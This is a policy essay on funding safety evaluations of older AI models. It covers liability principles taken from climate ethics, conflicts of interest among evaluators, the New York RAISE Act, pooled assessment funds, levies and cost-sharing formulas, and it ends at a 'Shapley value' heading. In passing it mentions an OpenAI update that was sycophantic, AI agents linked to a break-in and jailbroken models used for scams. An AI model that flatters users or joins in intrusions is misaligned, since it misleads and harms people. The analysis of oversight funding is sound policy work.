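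The Court accepts that a new rule can govern the future effects of an older situation. The AI Act's deadline for old models is probably acceptable on that basis when a provider still sells access, because the provider can raise its price, comply or stop selling. The position of an open-weight model is closer to that of the solar panels. Meta gave Llama 3.1 405B away in 2024 and cannot recall the released copies or recover new costs by selling them. A modest duty to document the model, with two years to comply, is probably still defensible. A law that made Meta finance all future testing and repair because of the 2024 release would face a much stronger challenge.

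The same directive has another payment rule for household electronics sold up to 13 August 2005, such as old televisions. The producers on the market when the disposal costs arise share those costs, for example in proportion to their current share of sales of that type of equipment. If disposing of old televisions costs €10 million in a year, a company with 30% of that year's television sales pays €3 million, even if it made none of the old sets. A producer that has left the market pays nothing. The Vysočina Wind ruling did not change this rule.

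Lawmakers could charge the developers that sell AI models in the EU today for tests of older models. This would be safer than billing developers for past releases, because each developer's share would depend on its current sales, and the developer could include the charge in its prices. The charge could also fund tests of a model whose developer had disappeared. But a company that entered the market in 2026 would have to help pay for testing models that its competitors released before it existed.

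## Reasons for charging one developer rather than another

The European rule for old televisions makes companies pay to dispose of sets they never made. A similar charge for AI models might be lawful, but a developer charged for testing a competitor's old model would reasonably ask why. Philosophers have studied this kind of question mostly in relation to climate change, because many of the people whose emissions warmed the planet did not know of the danger and are now dead. Simon Caney's *Climate Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three common answers: the people who should pay are those who caused the problem, those who benefited, or those most able to pay.

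These answers concern greenhouse gases, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. Suppose a small company called Alder released a chatbot model in early 2022, when no standard for testing dangerous capabilities existed. Birch, a larger rival, read Alder's published methods and used them to build better models. Alder now takes in $3 million a year and Birch $6 billion. Alder still sells access to the old model, and testing it against a new standard and adding a filter would cost $600,000.

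The company that does the work does not have to be the one that pays. Caney points out that a developing country might be the right one to switch to clean energy while richer countries cover the cost. Likewise, only Alder can add a filter to its closed model, but Birch could still pay for it.

### Charging whoever caused the problem

Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children: clean up your own mess. Shue argues that a party that imposes costs on others without their consent takes an unfair advantage, because it keeps the benefits for itself. The others are entitled to have equality restored, so the party should carry extra burdens in future that are at least as large as the advantage it took. By this reasoning Alder should pay the whole $600,000, because it sold a model whose risks fell partly on strangers,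 and Birch had no part in that release.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives Filan a related argument about AI, based on incentives. A developer and its customer, he says, can agree on a price that ignores the danger to everybody else. If the developer has to pay for harm to outsiders, it has a reason to weigh that danger before releasing a model, and to wait if it isn't confident the model is safe. Weil doesn't want to rely entirely on detailed safety rules, because most of the expertise is in the companies and even they don't yet know how to build safe systems.

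Billing Alder in 2026 can't change what it did in 2022, so the incentive argument supports the charge only if it leads other developers to expect similar bills for their own releases. Shue's argument from fairness doesn't depend on that expectation.

Both arguments depend on a link between Alder's model and the problem. *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney 2005) distinguishes two kinds of link. Sometimes people can trace a particular harm to a particular polluter, who pays for it. But nobody can tell which part of global warming came from a given power station, so polluters have to pay for the damage as a group, each in proportion to its emissions. AI models can cause both kinds of harm. Investigators traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but a general rise in online fraud would be more like global warming, and dividing the cost would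 require some measure of each model's contribution. The cost of testing Alder's model is easy to trace to Alder, because nobody would have to pay it if Alder had not released the model.

Caney also considers the principle incomplete without an account of what the polluter was entitled to do. If some emissions are acceptable, a country should pay only for the excess. Alder could argue that every useful model carries some risk, and that nobody had set a limit on that risk in 2022. Judging Alder by a 2026 standard would resemble Eric Neumayer's proposal to hold countries responsible for all past emissions above an equal share per person. Caney objects that past generations could not have known that this was their share. His objection is stronger against penalising Alder for failing the new standard than against charging it for the test, since paying for a test does not imply that Alder did anything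 wrong.

### What the early developer could have known

Alder's best defence is that it could not have known about the danger. Caney calls this excusable ignorance and thinks it is extremely harsh to make people pay for effects they could not have anticipated.

Shue argues that this objection confuses punishment with responsibility. The owners of early coal-burning factories could not have known what carbon dioxide would do, so it would be unfair to punish them, for example with double or triple damages. But he thinks it is fair to hold them responsible for the damage itself, because someone who breaks a thing and expects another person to clean it up is treating that person as a servant. Caney asks why, if it is wrong to punish people who could not have known, it is acceptable to make them pay. In his view, Shue considers the interests of the people who need protection but not the interests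 of the people who have to pay.

One compromise may be to cap Alder's share at its profit from the old model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers think the excuse is much weaker if the polluter benefited from the harmful activity, because paying might then leave it no worse off than if it had never acted. If Alder has made $2 million in profit from the model, paying $600,000 for repairs would still leave it better off than if it had never released the model, but paying $5 million would not. Capping its share at $2 million would meet much of Caney's objection.

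The date of release matters too. Caney reports that the philosopher Peter Singer rejects the excuse of ignorance for emissions after 1990, while Neumayer's cut-off is the mid-1980s. For large AI developers, a comparable date might be 2023. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing a general fear of misuse, but the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023 was much more specific. Outside experts had tested the model for risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that year saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,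 published in December, committed the companies to testing for dangerous capabilities.

A developer can know that models are dangerous in general without knowing about a particular flaw. OpenAI had not tested the faulty GPT-4o update for sycophancy, but its expert testers had doubts about the update, so ignorance is a poor excuse. Ignorance would be a better excuse if a hidden ability appeared only when later evaluators gave the model 20 times as many tokens as anyone normally used when it was released.

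Alder has a fairly good excuse for its conduct in 2022, because it released its model before most of these documents existed. The excuse is weaker for 2026, when Alder was still selling access, because each year that it keeps the model on sale it makes a new decision with more information. Shue makes a similar point about industrial countries, which kept emitting greenhouse gases long after they could no longer plead ignorance. For open-weight copies already in circulation, the developer's excuse still depends on what it knew at release.

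Another reply, which Caney mentions in a footnote, is that polluters might have had enough reason to be cautious even before the evidence was conclusive. Alder might likewise have had enough reason to be cautious, even if it did not know that its model was dangerous, because it knew that nobody had checked.

Some companies don't know about a model's problems because somebody misled them. Caney (2020), in *Notes to Climate Justice*, gives the example of drivers who bought cars with good emissions results, not knowing that the manufacturer had fooled the testing equipment. A modifier that chose a base model because of its developer's false safety results would have a similar excuse, and the developer should pay for the problems those results concealed.

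Strict liability avoids much of this argument because it does not depend on fault. Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. He argues that under ordinary negligence law, a developer that had done all the standard tests would probably not be liable if someone later jailbroke its model and ran a huge scam with it, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He says that developers' engineers have known this.

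Under Weil's proposal, Alder could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful, but it could still argue that nobody in 2022 could have foreseen this type of harm. Strict liability covers only foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous.

Strict liability also needs a moral defence, since Caney's question about people who could not have known applies to legal rules too. The most convincing reason to charge a careful blaster is that the loss would otherwise fall on a passer-by who was just as careful and gained nothing from the explosion. This reasoning applies well to people whom a model harms, but less clearly to the cost of a test when nobody has been harmed yet.

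### Charging whoever benefited

In Caney's version of the beneficiary-pays principle, if a policy pursued by others has made someone better off and has contributed to harming third parties, that person has a duty to help deal with the harm. Caney stresses that this abandons the polluter-pays principle instead of revising it, because the beneficiary may not have polluted at all.

Under this principle Birch might have to pay, because it benefited when Alder published its methods, and the model Alder built with them may put other people at risk. But the part of Alder's work that helped Birch may have nothing to do with the danger. Perhaps Birch learned a cheaper way to train models, while the risk comes from weak safeguards on Alder's chatbot. If publishing the methods and selling the chatbot count as one policy, Birch benefited from that policy and owes something, but if they count as separate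 policies, it owes nothing. Treating them as separate seems fairer to Birch, because Alder could have published the methods without selling the chatbot.

Even if there is a link, the benefit is hard to measure. If Birch would have discovered the same method itself six months later, it gained only a six-month head start. To put a price on that, an investigator would need Birch's research records and a good guess about what would have happened otherwise. Cursor's Composer 2 is an easier case, because Cursor has said that about a quarter of the compute came from Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5's share of the profit could still be different, since customers also pay for Cursor's editor and for what Cursor's own training added.

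Caney raises a stranger difficulty, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had different children, so people alive today would not have existed and can't say that they would have been poorer. This matters less for companies. Birch was in business before Alder's release, so investigators can at least ask how Birch would have done without that release. Even if a start-up would never have existed without an earlier model, its founders and investors would have, and they are the ones who gained.

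Birch might also have paid for the benefit already, by buying a licence from Alder. When rich countries say that poor countries gained from industrialisation too, Shue replies that the poor countries have mostly had to pay for whatever they received. In that case, Birch could make the same reply. But the licence fee would not help the people whom Alder's model puts at risk unless Alder spent some of it on testing or repairs.

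One developer's influence on another is just as hard to trace when it leads to harm. Weil thinks Meta plausibly helped other developers catch up by releasing Llama 3.1, and that this sort of release could push leading companies to launch products too hastily. If one of those products hurt somebody, he writes, the victim could not plausibly sue the developer that released the earlier model, even though the release materially increased the risk.

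### Charging whoever can best afford it

Under Shue's ability-to-pay principle, when several parties are bound to contribute to a common endeavour, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He gives the example of three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year in a place where survival costs $750. If all three must give the same share of their income, one third, the richest is left with $6,000 and the next with $2,000, but the poorest has only $600, which is not enough to live on.

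This argument is weaker for companies, because a company has no right to survive. There is still a practical reason to protect a small developer. If Alder had released an open-weight model and the bill bankrupted it, the model would become an orphan, with no developer left to publish corrections.

Birch could also deny that it has a duty to contribute. A test suite that every developer needs is plausibly a shared project, but a filter for Alder's chatbot is much less so. A legislature could make Birch contribute to both, but it would need a reason other than Birch's wealth.

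*Introducing Climate Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2021) raises a similar objection. If the duty to pay doesn't depend on having caused the problem, its basis is unclear. The principle might also create perverse incentives when people become more able to pay by doing something valuable. Birch may be rich partly because customers trust its careful work, and it would then be paying for a less careful competitor.

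Shue accepts that charging those with more resources may discourage people from earning more, but he doesn't think this refutes the principle. The arrangement with the best incentives may not be fair, and society may not always want maximum production. Even when it does, people need some incentive to produce more, but not an unlimited one. The $600,000 bill is 20% of Alder's annual revenue but only 0.01% of Birch's, so it would hardly discourage Birch from growing.

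However, Shue's reply does not address the effect on Alder. A small developer that expects a richer company to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. To limit this, the developer that released the model could pay first, and others could cover only the rest.

Caney proposes that polluters should pay for their excess emissions since 1990. The most advantaged should cover the costs that remain because polluters are dead, were excusably ignorant or refuse to pay, and should also build institutions that discourage such refusals in future. He compares the most advantaged to a passer-by who has a duty to help a child drowning in a puddle despite not having pushed the child in.

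In the invented case, Alder would pay for whatever it could have foreseen, perhaps up to its profit from the old model. Birch and other large developers would pay the rest, or the full amount if Alder had closed. Birch might still object to paying for a competitor's model, but it would know that Alder had paid what it fairly could.

### The allocation key that fits each principle

*Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* sets out principles under which polluters pay in proportion to their contribution to climate change, beneficiaries according to how much they have benefited, and the wealthy in proportion to their wealth. For AI models, the nearest equivalents would be the harm or risk from the model, the revenue from it, and the developer's present resources.

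| Who should pay | Allocation key | Result for Alder's $600,000 bill | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever caused the problem | Harm done or risk created | Alder pays everything | The risk may be unknown until after the test |
| Whoever benefited | Revenue from the model, plus any traceable gain to others | Alder pays everything unless someone can trace Birch's gain | Open-weight models may earn nothing directly |
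| Whoever is most able | Present resources, such as total annual revenue | Birch pays all but about $300 | Careful companies may pay for careless ones |

Weil proposes a way that courts might put a figure on risk. In an example he gave Filan, a developer releases a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the smaller disaster and, with about eight billion people alive, 8,000 from extinction. Weil would add damages for such risks when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The jury would decide what risk the developer should have recognised at release. Experts would disagree widely about the probabilities, but Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough if juries are not systematically biased.

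Dividing a testing bill is easier because it requires knowing only the models' relative risks. If evaluators think one of two models is twice as dangerous as the other, the developer of the more dangerous model pays two thirds of the shared cost, whether the actual danger is large or small. Evaluators could set provisional shares from earlier tests and correct them after getting the new results.

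Revenue is simpler to measure but an imperfect guide to benefit. A developer can sell a lot of access to a model and still lose money on it. Meta gave Llama 3.1 away, so any benefit to Meta was indirect. Revenue since release is a better guide than this year's revenue, because a retired model may earn almost nothing now after earning a great deal in its first year.

Revenue is again a convenient measure of present resources, because companies already report it or can calculate it, but a company with high revenue may have little cash to spare. The $500 million threshold in the three US state laws is a crude test of ability to pay, since it puts the heavier duties on companies with more money. Shue would prefer a graduated scale, on which richer parties pay a higher rate. Under the strictest version, a company with twice the resources of another would pay at twice the rate, and therefore four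 times as much.

Different rules may suit different parts of a bill. All developers who need a test suite could share the cost of building it according to their resources, because building it comes closest to what Shue calls a common endeavour. Alder more obviously caused the cost of testing and repairing its own model, so it should be the first to pay that part, as far as it can.

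## Fees and pooled funds for evaluation

Developers have no organised way to share the cost of evaluations yet. A developer that wants an outside evaluation usually makes a private agreement with one evaluator, chooses the model and dates, and provides access and often computing power. Most of these agreements cover model launches. Nobody involved has a budget for retesting a two-year-old model, so an evaluator who wants to retest one has to find money elsewhere or persuade the developer to pay.

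### When a developer hires its own evaluator

An evaluator that needs a company's money or access has a reason not to upset the company. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate their terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

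Other industries have had the same problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

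The conflict may be worse for an earlier model. A developer can quietly fix a flaw found before launch, but a flaw found after millions of people have used the model casts doubt on what the developer said at release, and anyone suing over the model will want to read the test results. A developer therefore has little reason to commission such a test and some reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

METR tries to limit the problem by taking no payment. But its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, and METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for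 weighing the skills it needs against potential bias. Complete separation would be hard because the people who know enough to test these models have often worked with the people who build them.

Control over publication is another weak point. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR (2026), the companies had no editorial control but could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed. They could therefore keep the public from seeing some of the grounds for METR's conclusions.

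An evaluator that charges no fee has to raise the money from someone else. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's fundraising does not refute them, because donors can fund one well-known organisation and ignore the rest.

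### The evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic will pay for their work directly. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest.

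Anthropic seems to regard direct payment as a stopgap. It said that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to test parts of the arrangement with their own funds.

OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. It had just fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. That matters even if OpenAI is right about the firings, because an embedded evaluator who can read every document may still learn little about an old model if the people who built it won't talk.

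New laws mostly leave developers to hire and pay their own evaluators. In Illinois, large developers will commission their own yearly audits and publish summaries, as MINT Research notes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the government licenses to check AI companies. These organisations would report to federal overseers, which should make it harder for developers to hide bad results, but developers would still pay for the checks.

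In September, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, which was the purpose of Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the standards law, had also introduced SB 813, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that SB 813 failed this session, while CNBC and Jefferson Public Radio describe the signed standards law without giving its number, so it may be a late revival of SB 813 or a separate bill.

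Standards and a registry make it easier to find a competent evaluator, but they do not remove the financial tie between evaluators and the companies they assess. A group of experts appointed by the governor was due to report in November on whether California should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. However, companies that commission an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

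### New York's charge on large developers

Under section 1428(4) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's Department of Financial Services must charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. The law's $500 million revenue threshold applies to a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the charge appeared only in the final text, and California's law has no equivalent. An earlier amendment had removed the original bill's mandatory outside audits.

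The department has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises them to prepare for assessment payments, but the statute sets no amount, rate or billing date. The first bills will probably be small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the office responsible, DIGIT, had just made its first full-time hire. If the office cost $5 million a year and six developers split this equally, each would pay about $830,000, or less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law could charge.

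The statute also uses the term "pro rata", meaning in proportion, without specifying in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $6 million and three developers have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each, while shares based on revenue would be $3.6 million, $1.8 million and $600,000. The department could also base shares on each developer's number of models or users.

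New York has solved a similar problem for companies that deal in virtual currency. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, the supervisory part of their fee depends on the value of the currency they hold for customers and on their number of New York transactions. The state classes companies as small, medium or large on each measure. A comparable rule for AI might combine revenue with the number of frontier models in use. A company with many old models would then pay more, but it could also lower its fee by withdrawing them.

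The money can fund work on earlier models only if that work counts as "administering the obligations imposed by this article". Those obligations are mostly to publish and report information. If a 2025 model covered by the law caused a critical safety incident in 2027, the office would have to review the developer's report, and it could charge developers for the staff time. It could also collect information on older models for the yearly report on frontier model safety that it must produce from 2028. Regular retesting would be harder to fund this way, because the law does not require anyone to retest a model. The office could try to justify a single test as part of reviewing an incident, but a developer could reasonably object to paying for more than that.

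Another New York body, a research centre at Binghamton University, may be more useful. The governor launched it in November 2026, and it will test AI systems independently. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing from donations and capital, and that it will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers owned by a partnership between the state and private donors.

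According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026), a gap in this plan is that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This limit is serious for unreleased models but less so for earlier ones. The centre's scientists can download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one that is still on sale, and would need the developer's help only for records, retired models and versions without safeguards.

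### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose separating developers from evaluators through a common AI Assessment Fund. The largest AI companies would pay into the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They consider this comparable to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

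Those figures date from July 2025, and spending has grown a great deal since. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion or so of capital spending for the year. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Only part of this spending is for general-purpose AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The last column below assumes half, but the right share is uncertain.

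| Capital spending in 2026 | Contribution if all of it counts | Contribution if half of it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, $220 billion | $110 million | $55 million |
| Alphabet, about $200 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| All four companies, $725 billion (earlier plans) | $363 million | $181 million |

Even on the lower assumption, Amazon and Alphabet would each pay at least the top of the original range. The four companies together would contribute $181 million, about 13 times what METR received in 2024. One per cent of that would pay for two or three investigations on the scale of METR's work at OpenAI. Few evaluators are available, so the fund might struggle at first to spend its money well, and it would probably have to pay to train people before it could pay for many more tests.

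Capital spending is an awkward basis for dividing the charge, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies. A developer that rents $40 billion of computing a year may have little capital spending and would pay almost nothing, while the cloud company that built the data centre would pay the charge. The cloud company could pass it on in its prices, but not necessarily to the developer whose models need testing. A charge on all computing used for general-purpose AI, owned or rented, would work better, as long as it counted each dollar only once.

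Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement is meant partly to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods, reassign assessors to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

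A pooled fund would remove the developer's power to reward a friendly assessor with another contract. But the developer would still control access to its closed models, and unless a law required it to cooperate, it could turn away an assessor it disliked. Contributions would also be voluntary. A company that left the fund would save perhaps $50 million a year and could still use any tests that the fund published. Koivula and Tlaie look to AI companies, industry bodies, governments and insurers for the necessary commitment, but without a legal duty to pay, contributors might stop paying in a bad year.

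The fund could still choose a model because it is dangerous rather than because its developer is about to launch it, which private contracts rarely do. The proposal reserves no money for earlier models, so the fund's managers would have to make that choice. A simple rule might help, such as requiring that a tenth of the $181 million, or about $18 million a year, go to models more than a year old.

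### Two levies already in force

Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have already created similar compulsory charges. These do not cover AI models, but lawmakers in both places have had to settle questions that New York has left open.

In response to the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies, investment funds and brokers finance it through an annual fee. A listed company pays if its average market value exceeds $75 million, in proportion to that value. If listed companies owed $350 million in total, a company with 5% of their combined market value would pay $17.5 million. Auditors are not allowed to give a clean opinion to a company that is behind on its payment, so few companies have a reason to withhold it.

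Companies that pay this fee still hire and pay their own auditors, and the board checks a selection of the finished audits. Under an AI version, Anthropic could still pay Accenture, and the fee would fund a public body to repeat some of Accenture's tests. That body would review finished work, so it would naturally deal with models already on the market. Funding it would also cost much less than paying for every evaluation.

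Market value would be a poor way to divide an AI fee. Alphabet's value reflects its advertising business as well as its models, and a private company has no daily share price, only a valuation from its last funding round or share sale. Market value works for the accounting board's fee because every listed company has a market price and the fee is meant to protect shareholders.

The European fee is closer to what an AI regulator would need. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges them for the cost of supervision. In the first year, it charged them about €45 million in total. Each provider's share depends on its number of users, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year. If one provider reaches its limit, the others make up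 the difference.

The limit can change which platform pays more. Suppose supervision costs €30 million and two platforms share the bill. The first has 200 million users and a profit of €10 billion, and the second has 100 million users and a profit of €50 billion. If the bill were divided by users alone, they would pay €20 million and €10 million. But the first platform's limit is €5 million, so the second has to pay €25 million, five times as much as the first, although it has half as many users. A platform that made a loss would pay nothing, which Meta complained about when it challenged its fee. An AI levy with the same limit would exempt a loss-making developer with hundreds of millions of users and charge most of the bill to a profitable competitor.

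In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set Meta's and TikTok's supervision fees for the first year (cases T-55/24 and T-58/24). The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a more formal type of rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. It kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. The rulings did not overturn the principle that platforms should pay for their own supervision.

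New York's law is not subject to EU rules, but the department could face a similar argument if it chose a key and sent out invoices. Setting the key by regulation first would be safer. For the AI Act, the ruling suggests that a future EU fee should define its key carefully, because a model's users are harder to count than a platform's. A person may use one model through five products without knowing it, and nobody can count the users of a downloaded copy.

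### Insurers as assessors

A levy makes an evaluator independent of the company it tests, but the evaluator still loses nothing if it misses a danger. AI Frontiers argues for solving this with compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to insure against harm their models might cause, and insurers would examine the models before setting a price. An insurer that was too lenient would eventually have to pay claims out of its own funds. By contrast, a verification organisation that the developer selects and pays has a financial incentive to be lenient, and competition between such organisations could make the problem worse.

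Insurance and safety inspection have long been linked. Koivula and Tlaie begin their article with a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German bodies that now inspect cars and many other products. Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to charge less to developers whose models pass a credible outside assessment.

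Insurance suits earlier models mainly because policies renew every year. An insurer that covers every model a developer has on the market must ask each year what those models can do now, even if the developer has released nothing new. The insurer would also have a reason to pay for a test if it expected the test to prevent losses greater than its cost. Suppose a policy covers up to $500 million of harm and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim from an old model at 1% a year, for an expected annual loss of $5 million. If a $700,000 investigation led to a repair that halved the risk, it would reduce the insurer's expected loss by $2.5 million a year.

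With a policy limit of $10 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000, so the same investigation would no longer be worthwhile, even though the danger to the public has not changed. If a law required insurance, the minimum cover it set would therefore determine how much testing insurers paid for. They would have little reason to investigate disasters that cost far more than a low limit, but they might refuse to offer cover if the limit was high. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks can be systemic and global, so one flaw might lead to claims from many customers at once, which car insurers seldom face.

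An insurer could also refuse to cover earlier models instead of testing them. Many liability policies cover claims made during the policy year but exclude harm from anything the customer did before a fixed date. An insurer that set the date at January 2027 would exclude harm from the release of every model now in use. A legislature that wanted insurers to test old models would have to restrict such exclusions, which would raise premiums for the companies with the most dangerous old models.

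Insurers would have to hire from the same small group of experts as everyone else, and they have few past claims to help them estimate the risk. They also care about harm only if a court is likely to make their customer pay for it. Insurance is therefore more promising as an addition to a levy than as a replacement, at least until liability for AI is clearer.

### Whether new companies would pay for old models

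A levy on current AI developers could make a newcomer pay for other companies' products, as the European charge for old televisions can. How soon the newcomer would start to pay depends on the formula for dividing the levy among developers.

| Charge | Who pays | Key | When a new company starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York assessment | Large frontier developers | "Pro rata", not yet defined | The year after group revenue passes $500 million |
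| AI Assessment Fund (proposal) | Leading AI companies | Capital spending on general-purpose AI | As soon as it joins and builds data centres |
| US audit board fee, applied to AI | Companies above a set value | Market value | When its value passes the threshold |
| EU platform fee, applied to AI | Services with at least 45 million EU users | Users, limited by profit | When it has enough users, if it makes a profit |

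Basing contributions on capital spending is hardest on newcomers, because they have to spend before they earn. A company that joined the fund and spent $20 billion on AI data centres would owe $10 million before releasing its first model, while an established developer that had finished building might owe very little. New York's revenue threshold protects a start-up but not a new AI business inside a large group, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

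The amounts for evaluation alone are likely to be modest. Suppose a levy raises $100 million a year, spends a fifth of it on testing earlier models, and charges a new company 5% of the total. The newcomer then contributes $1 million to testing earlier models. If half of that spending goes on test suites the newcomer needs for its own releases, it pays only $500,000 for work that concerns other companies' products. This is somewhat unfair, but the cost is small for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The fairness objection would be much stronger if the levy also paid for repairs or compensation, which have no obvious upper limit.

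Established developers can also benefit from how these charges work. A developer whose revenue falls below $500 million stops paying New York's assessment the following year, even if people still use its models, and the remaining companies cover its share. A newcomer would then pay part of the share of a competitor that had shrunk or left the market.

A levy could avoid most of this by using the split suggested for Alder and Birch. All current developers would share the cost of building tests, and the fund would pay for testing an old model only when the company that released it had closed or could not afford the published price. A developer that paid for a test would still not choose the evaluator, which would get its money and instructions from the fund. In the example, if the original developers paid for all but $2 million of the work on specific old models, the newcomer's share of that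 work would fall from $500,000 to $100,000.

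## Formulas for dividing one evaluation bill

When several developers have to fund the same tests, different formulas for splitting the cost can all sound fair but produce very different bills. In this invented example, a regulator commissions a suite of hacking tests with three levels of difficulty. The first level costs $1 million to build, the second another $2 million and the third another $3 million, for a total of $6 million. Developer A's old model can barely hack, so it needs only the first level. B's model needs the first two levels, and C's needs all three.

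If they bought the tests separately, A would pay $1 million, B $3 million and C $6 million, because each would have to build every level its model needed. These stand-alone costs add up to $10 million, so sharing one suite saves $4 million. The formula determines how that saving is divided.

### Equal and proportional shares

The simplest formula divides the total bill *T* by the number of developers *n*:

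share of each developer = *T* ÷ *n*

Each developer pays $2 million. The regulator needs almost no data for this, but developer A pays twice its stand-alone cost, partly for evaluation levels that its model never undergoes.

A proportional formula uses an allocation key. If *wᵢ* is developer *i*'s amount of the key, such as its revenue, then:

share of developer *i* = *T* × *wᵢ* ÷ (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

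Suppose A has 50% of the three companies' current revenue, B has 30% and C has 20%. A then pays $3 million, B $1.8 million and C $1.2 million. A pays three times its stand-alone cost, while C, whose model needs the most testing, pays a fifth of its own.

Both results fail the stand-alone test, under which nobody should pay more than acting alone would cost them. Li, Xu and van den Brink (2021), in *Sharing the cost of cleaning up a polluted river*, write the test as *xᵢ* ≤ *c*(*i*), where *xᵢ* is a party's share and *c*(*i*) is its stand-alone cost. In a voluntary scheme, a developer charged more than this would save money by leaving and buying its own evaluation. A law can stop A from leaving, but most of A's $3 million would still be a subsidy to B and C. A legislature might want that subsidy because A can best afford it, but it should then justify the charge as a subsidy.

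The stand-alone cost limit has to apply to groups of developers as well as to each developer. If A's share stopped at $1 million and B and C divided the other $5 million by revenue, B would pay $3 million and C $2 million. Each would stay within its own limit, but A and B together would pay $4 million for tests they could have bought as a pair for $3 million. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet the limit for every possible group the "core".

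### The Shapley value

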